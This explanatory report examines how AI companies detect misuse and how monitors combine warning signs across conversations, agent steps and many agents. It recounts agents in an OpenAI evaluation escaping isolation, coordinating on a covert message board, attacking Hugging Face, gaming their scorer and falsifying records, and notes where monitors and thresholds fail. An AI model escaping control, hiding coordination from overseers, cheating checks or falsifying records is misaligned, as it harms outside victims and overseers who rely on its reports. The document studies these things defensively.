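4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones, which analysts can browse.

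Four filters are meant to keep private information from the analysts. Anthropic instructs the model to omit it from the conversation summaries and again from the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Finally, another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

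This process revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Text matching can find exact copies, but Clio also groups requests with the same meaning but different wording.

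Clio can also show where a classifier fails. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison cannot reveal a type of misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss.

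### How reliable is Clio?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 broad subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it was right 84% of the time. The researchers think the lower figure is partly due to Claude's tendency to avoid engaging with such material, which also made the test conversations worse. When people checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations, they judged 96% of them accurate.

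These are good results for sorting conversations by subject, but they don't measure how many coordinated campaigns Clio would find. Researchers could test this by hiding known campaigns of different sizes in ordinary traffic and counting how many the analysts notice. Tamkin and colleagues also say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it only identifies patterns across many conversations.

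In the privacy test, about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The grader was a model that had been right on 98% of a separate set of difficult examples. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's estimate of Clio's costs, there were only about 50 clusters, and finding no failures among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that the filters could fail together, which is plausible because three of the four depend on a language model recognising private information.

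The privacy results apply only to ordinary use of Clio. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, because these privacy protections might discard a group of five accounts working together. Authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts.

### Summarising one user's history

Sumers and colleagues describe hierarchical summarisation, a system that examines one user in depth. Anthropic introduced it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which the company launched in October 2024.

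A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and any effects outside the conversation. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns the activity to a harm category and cites typical interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report suggests misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

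The random sample helps guard against a misleading choice of citations. Reports can also include harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically mention.

Sumers and colleagues report that human raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, about 12 summaries in a report on 300 interactions would be too inaccurate to judge harm. Those errors matter little if the pattern appears in 100 interactions, but a lot if it appears in only three.

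The first model also selects what is important in each interaction without access to the others, so it might reasonably omit a detail that becomes significant only when it recurs 50 times. Separate alarms on each sensor lose evidence in the same way. The raters judged completeness one interaction at a time too, so they could have missed the same details.

Anthropic checked the final reports' harm classifications against reviewers' judgements, but Sumers and colleagues do not give the results. The review process seems better at finding false alarms than missed cases, because reviewers read the underlying interactions only after a report persuaded them that something might be wrong.

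Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful use Anthropic found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. Serious misuse may have been rare, or the system may have missed it.

### Linking accounts

Summarising each account's history separately works poorly if one user has many accounts. Suppose 20 accounts belong to one operation, and each has 20 conversations with the flag rates from the earlier example. With an alarm at three flags per account, only six or seven of the accounts would trigger it. If the company knows the accounts are linked, it can count the flags across all 400 conversations. A misusing group would have about 40, compared with four in an ordinary group with independent flags. An alarm at 15 would almost never miss the misusing group, and fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary groups would trigger it.

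Linking also preserves evidence after a ban. Otherwise, a banned user who opens a new account would start with no history.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case in which links between accounts mattered more than the content of their exchanges. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which Anthropic's terms prohibit doing with Claude without permission. Anthropic says that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer.

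One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Nothing in that prompt alone would justify a classifier flag. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. Other companies had seen the actors behind some of the campaigns on their own services.

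The strength of a link depends on how many unrelated users would share it by chance. In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that had sought help with developing malicious software. Many were active in the same narrow time windows, which suggests a connection, but people in the same country often work similar hours. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send fraudulent messages. An email address usually belongs to one person, so that single match is much stronger evidence.

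OpenAI has also been cautious about weak links. A social media account from one influence operation posted images that fake accounts from an earlier operation had shared. OpenAI said this strengthened the impression of a connection but was not enough to establish one.

Linking accounts correctly can still produce a misleading result. Twenty engineers at a security company may share a payment method, a network and working hours, and together they could easily collect 40 flags. Pooling their conversations would make their work look like a coordinated attack, for the same reason that a single specialist's work looks like misuse.

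### Evidence spread over several companies

Some operations use models from several companies, so no single company has all the evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 of the supposed people on the apps and talked to at least 25,000 users. Other companies' models suggested replies for hired workers and produced profile pictures.

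The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the exchanges it sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued to play its part. A company that only edited the profile pictures would have had even less reason to suspect fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave the other companies the relevant details.

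OpenAI reports a similar benefit from sharing information. It says Anthropic's published report exposing an operation enabled it to link that operation to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. This kind of exchange was missing when United's warning about the approach to Dulles did not reach TWA's pilots.

Blocking a request may not stop the operation behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI could connect the refusal with the outcome only because the user came back. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose accounts had ChatGPT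 edit their work reports. One such report can explain many earlier requests that were ambiguous on their own.

### The cost to privacy

To combine conversations, a company has to store and link them, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company applies the rule of three flags in 20 conversations to a million accounts, of which 1,000 are misusing the model. With the specialists from the earlier example, the rule flags about 320 misusing accounts and 7,000 ordinary ones. Reviewers would have to investigate about 22 innocent users for every misuser they found.

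Summaries can reduce this intrusion by letting a reviewer dismiss many cases without reading the conversations. But a summary of someone's requests can be as sensitive as the requests, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to both in its hierarchical system. Tamkin and colleagues chose not to let Clio analyse conversations by location, which protects users but removes an attribute that might have revealed a coordinated group.

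Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' conversations, which limits what it can combine later. After several cases involving research on viruses and toxins, Anthropic argued that to offer its most advanced help in biology safely, it needs to retain some data and have information about users and their institutions. The argument is strongest when the content of a request doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. The same work on a toxin could lead to a painkiller or a weapon, so a classifier that reads only the request has to block both or allow both. The argument is weaker for everyday uses, where a missed case does less harm and the loss of privacy affects many more people.

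### What outsiders cannot verify

Nearly all the public evidence about these methods comes from the companies that use them. They publish cases they caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from their reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it chose because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment. The sample therefore probably underrepresents accounts that left little evidence, where combining weak signals would matter most.

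The reports also seldom show how an investigation began. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. A case that seems to show the value of pooling conversations may have started with a tip, so investigators already knew which accounts to compare.

Outsiders cannot inspect the payment records and network data behind an attribution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, which is a reason to want independent confirmation but not evidence that the accusation is wrong. AI companies also can't see what happens outside their own services. OpenAI, for example, estimated the scale of one romance scam from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and says it could not verify their claims. Outside evidence exists for some cases. The FBI, for instance, publicly warned about a fake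 legal service that OpenAI also described.

An independent tester could measure detection by opening accounts that imitate known patterns of misuse without causing harm, then recording how many the company finds and how long it takes. Measuring false alarms would be harder because the company would have to let an outsider review a random sample of flagged accounts, which would expose users' conversations to another reader.

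## How are warning signs combined across an AI agent's steps and across many agents?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A coding agent might read a settings file, list the other machines on its network, try a password and copy a folder. An engineer repairing a fault or an intruder could do the same things. An AI monitor (a program that scores what an AI system does) therefore has to judge the whole run of steps. When many agents work side by side, warning signs may also be spread across runs that nobody reads together.

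### Joining the scores of one run

The simplest monitors score each step separately and then combine the scores. As with sensors, the maximum detects one very odd step well, and the mean detects many slightly odd ones well. But runs differ in length, which affects both rules. In the table, one step of a run scores 4 standard deviations too high, and each rule has a false alarm rate of 5% per run.

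| Steps in the run | Detection rate, maximum | Detection rate, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 35% |
| 200 | 72% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 6% |

Averaging the anomaly scores of an agent's steps dilutes a bad step's score. Taking the maximum works better, but only if the alarm threshold rises with the number of steps, from 2.6 for ten steps to 3.9 for a thousand. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that with a fixed threshold that 5% of healthy steps exceed, 40% of healthy ten-step runs and 64% of healthy twenty-step runs would raise an alarm. These figures assume that false alarms at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, the rate for ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

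When trouble starts late in a run, a running total such as a CUSUM works better than the mean of the whole run. If only the last 40 of 200 steps score higher, by 0.7 each, the mean of the whole run rises by 2.0 of its standard deviations, while the mean of those 40 steps rises by 4.4 of its own. A CUSUM gets much of this benefit even when no one knows where the trouble began.

If the monitor scores each step without its context, none of these rules can detect that two steps came in the wrong order. An agent that deletes a folder and then asks for permission would have the same maximum and mean scores as one that asks first. To tell them apart, the monitor must read the steps in sequence.

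### From scores to alarms

A company also has to choose a threshold, and Gao's experiments show that this can go badly even when the scores are good. Gao tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). In one experiment, an agent encountered a planted instruction while using a tool, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao treated the ten attempts as one unit and used the highest score, because someone would have to review a false alarm on any attempt.

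The first three rows of the table report results for a monitor that combined a probe with a program that read the visible text. The last row reports them for a probe alone, and its AUC is for single attempts.

| What the monitor had to detect | AUC | Detected at a 5% limit on false alarms | Detected at a 10% limit | Actual false alarm rate at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
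| Requests the model would refuse | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Agent follows a planted instruction | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| The same, probe alone | 0.92 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

At the 5% limit on false alarms, the probe in the last row detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, despite its high AUC. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, but under a strict limit the probe can flag only the highest scores. A few safe attempts with very high scores are enough to push the threshold above nearly all the unsafe ones.

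The third row has a different problem, which is too many false alarms. Gao set the threshold on 100 healthy cases to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate on new cases was 20%. For a similar probe with a rate of 18.7%, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. The new cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold, as they would if a company gave its agents a new kind of task.

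A company may also have too few healthy examples to set a threshold. If 5% of healthy tasks exceed some score, the chance that n independent healthy tasks all stay below it is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a company needs at least 59 independent healthy tasks to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of healthy tasks will exceed its threshold. Lowering that limit to 1% requires at least 299. A thousand steps from the same task don't help much, because they are not independent. In another experiment, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent healthy tasks and so set no threshold.

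Combining different kinds of evidence helped in the first two experiments. Adding the probe to the text-reading program raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. It did not help with planted instructions. The experiment on planted instructions used one small model and one kind of attack, and it had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao had required in advance, so its result is a reason for caution but weak evidence about probes in general.

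### Models that read the whole run

A language model can read a whole run and take the order of its steps into account. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 answers and records of reasoning. Half contained misbehaviour, and each of these had a harmless counterpart for the same task. The models missed between less than 10% and about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between misses and false alarms was −0.54).

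This trade-off depends partly on how readily each model raises an alarm. The monitors answered only yes or no, so an operator could not adjust a threshold to balance misses against false alarms.

Misbehaviour was hardest to detect when it was spread out. Yang and colleagues' tests included cases in which a hint in the prompt had led a model to a wrong answer, often by slightly distorting its reasoning in several places. Most monitors missed many of these cases. Monitors that had to quote evidence missed fewer explicit violations, such as harmful instructions, but had a higher false alarm rate. Requiring quotes barely helped with the misleading hints, probably because there was no single passage to quote.

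Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour did not make it reliable at catching another. One small model missed 59% of insecure code before training on similar examples and none afterwards, but the trained model missed 86% of programming answers that exploited loopholes in the task. Yang and colleagues chose mostly cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer ones may do considerably better. The benchmark also consists largely of single answers, which are easier to read than a run with hundreds of tool calls.

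### Passing cases on to people

Reading every run with a strong model is expensive, and having people read them costs far more. A company can instead use a cheap monitor to choose which runs a better model reads, and that model can choose which runs people read. As an invented example, suppose agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 100 of these are harmful.

| Stage | Harmful runs passed on | Healthy runs passed on |
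|---|---|---|
| Probe flags 80% of harmful runs and 5% of healthy ones | 80 | 4,995 |
| Model passes on 90% of these harmful runs and 2% of these healthy ones | 72 | 100 |

Reviewing the remaining 172 runs at half an hour each would take people 86 hours a day, compared with about 2,500 hours for everything the probe flagged. But the second row assumes that the two monitors err independently. If the model also tends to wrongly flag the healthy runs that the probe wrongly flags, it might send 20% of them to people. People would then receive 1,071 runs a day, 93% of them healthy.

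The 20 harmful runs that the probe misses never reach the better model. If the probe scores steps separately, these will often be runs in which every step looked ordinary, which the better model was supposed to catch. Sending the model a random sample of unflagged runs would at least show how many the probe misses.

### Signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some escaped this isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

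In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat the program that scored them. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

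OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several signs that people noticed between the first message on 12 May, during training, and the discovery on 20 July.

| Date | Sign | Who noticed it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Did not yet see what it implied |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Let the evaluation continue |
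| 5 July | The package store had failed and contained unauthorised changes | A monitoring system, then incident responders | Took the store offline and revoked the agents' access |
| 16 July | An attack by autonomous AI agents | Hugging Face | Disclosed it publicly |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Investigated and began revoking credentials |

Not all of these signals were weak. On 27 June, the responders traced the scanning to agents that were using the package store to post messages to each other and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the responders decided not to stop the evaluation. They may have found the activity easy to explain, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses.

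OpenAI acknowledges that eight days later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or did not recognise its importance. One of its teams had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it in June. The responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents started a new board the next day. As with GM's ignition switch, the company had the information, but the decision-makers did not have all of it.

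OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had affected OpenAI too. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

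The shared credentials strongly linked the two companies' evidence. Until the companies compared them, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who was behind it, and OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know what the agents had done outside. Agents had also entered accounts at other companies, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, so other organisations also held evidence and had even less reason to suspect OpenAI.

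OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Agents in such tests may often scan the network harmlessly, but pausing a test usually does little harm compared with an intrusion, so even a fairly high false alarm rate would have been acceptable.

### What single runs showed

A monitor could have found strong evidence by reading single runs. Agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined the attack. One agent, on finding the message board, wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". When a single run contains evidence this strong, the difficulty is getting somebody to read it.

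Random sampling might have been enough to find an attacker by 11 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5%, and a random sample of 50 runs would have had an 83% chance of including at least one. In the first few hours of the new board, only about 50 agents had found it, and a sample of the same size would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of them.

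At that early stage, counting across agents would probably have worked better. Suppose one healthy agent in 1,000 leaves an unexpected entry in the package store. Among 20,000 healthy agents, an average of 20 would do so, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Another 50 would raise the count by 11 standard deviations, even though each entry might look like a minor error. But a hundred agents given the same broken task may all respond in the same odd but harmless way. A monitor would have to compare agents with others on the same task, or read the entries.

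Some behaviour made sense only when viewed alongside other runs. Agents risked failing their own tasks by doing experiments to get information for the group, which could look like incompetence in a single run. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often divided them further. Wijk and colleagues traced work received in nine of 30 randomly chosen runs back to this agent. A monitor with access to all the runs could have noticed this common source, much as 007 locates a faulty link from the routes that pass through it.

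OpenAI says that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards in the evaluation to measure what the models could do. The claim is plausible because the agents described their plans openly, but one known incident isn't enough to estimate how often the same guardrails would raise false alarms in an ordinary hacking test. OpenAI now plans to monitor agents' written reasoning more widely and to centralise its incident response. Centralising incident response is more relevant to the events of 27 June, when people had already detected the problem.

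### Finding the messages behind a decision

After an agent has done something forbidden, an investigator may want to know which messages from other agents led to it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tests this with 2,520 artificial conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages, some of which supported a forbidden action such as switching off an audit log. In some conversations, one planted message was enough to prompt the action. In others, the agent needed two or three facts together, or could rely on any one of several interchangeable messages.

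GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, read each conversation and had to list every message that supported the action, without being told how many there were. It listed exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of the 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on all 1,779 it answered but refused the other 741.

This is an impressive result for diagnosis, but the models had been told which action to explain. In another test on the same conversations, they had to estimate how likely the messages were to lead to the forbidden action, without being told that anything had gone wrong. With the alarm threshold set at 50%, Astra detected 66% of the harmful conversations and Google's Gemini 4 Argon detected 95%. Neither raised a false alarm on 2,520 decoys, in which the names had been changed so that the facts no longer fitted together.

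Real messages are probably harder than Chidichimo's planted ones, which contained exactly the facts needed for the action and so differed clearly from the filler around them. Agents writing for their own purposes may mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones, or refer to something they discussed elsewhere. Many real messages may also each influence a decision slightly, leaving no clear line between the messages that mattered and the rest. The test conversations were also far shorter than the 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face incident, though length alone may not be the main obstacle, because Astra also did well on a few artificial conversations with 500 messages.

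Chidichimo also let agents write their own messages in two simulated workplaces, where 503 of their 4,200 decisions broke the rules. With the threshold set to allow as many alarms as there were violations, 72% of Astra's alarms were correct when it had to predict violations in advance, and 98% were correct when it was given the action itself. The threshold also transferred poorly. When it was set on conversations under neutral conditions and applied to agents with incentives or under pressure, the detection rate was only 1% (95% interval, 1% to 72%). Gao found the same weakness in probes.

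There was no planted group in these conversations, so Chidichimo tested explanations by deleting messages and asking the agent to decide again. Let h(M) be the agent's support for an action, measured as the log-odds, when it can see all the messages M. The necessity of message i is the support lost by deleting it, and its sufficiency is the support it provides alone:

necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

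sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

If three messages each give the same false reason for switching off a log, any one of them is enough to cause the violation, so deleting only one changes almost nothing. In the artificial conversations with three interchangeable messages, deleting only the most necessary one left the violation rate at 99%. Chidichimo's method, which searches for groups of messages to delete, reduced it to 10%.

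Of the 485 violations that this method could analyse in the agents' own conversations, 61% had several interchangeable causes and 17% had a single cause. Only 5% clearly needed two or more messages together, and another 17% were mixed. Harmless-looking facts that become dangerous only in combination were uncommon, and repetition mattered much more. But all the violations came from one of the two workplaces, and the agents used an older model, Llama 3.3. In the artificial conversations, the same model acted on three jointly required facts only 12% of the time. A more capable agent might combine such facts more often.

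### The cost of records and review

Computing a score at each step can take very little compute. Gao found that copying the activations for a probe slowed a small model by less than 0.1%, although this does not include running the probe. Storing the activations is harder, because each copy took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text. With 100,000 runs a day and 200 steps in each, that would be roughly 80 to 860 terabytes a day. A company could store only the scores, but investigators could not then apply a better probe to old runs.

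Analysing a conversation by deletion takes many more tokens. Chidichimo's method processed 143,000 tokens for an average conversation with 50 messages and 4.6 million for one with 500, because it rereads the conversation for each deletion it tries. If the number of tokens continued to grow with the square of the conversation's length, explaining one decision by an agent that had read all 70,000 messages would take about 90 billion. Asking a frontier model to read the conversation once uses far fewer tokens and worked about as well on the agents' own conversations, though Astra deleted twice as many messages to reduce violations by the same amount.

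A thorough review can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to study some 1,300 runs and the message board, or roughly $300 per run. That total included experiments, so routine screening would cost less. The runs were so long that the three researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

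They also found that agents had falsified parts of the records in about 7% of the runs, though only on a small scale. The agents expected the scorer to read these records and falsified them to hide how they had obtained their answers. Falsified records can mislead a monitor however well it combines the scores, so a company needs some records that the agents cannot change, such as network logs kept on a separate system.
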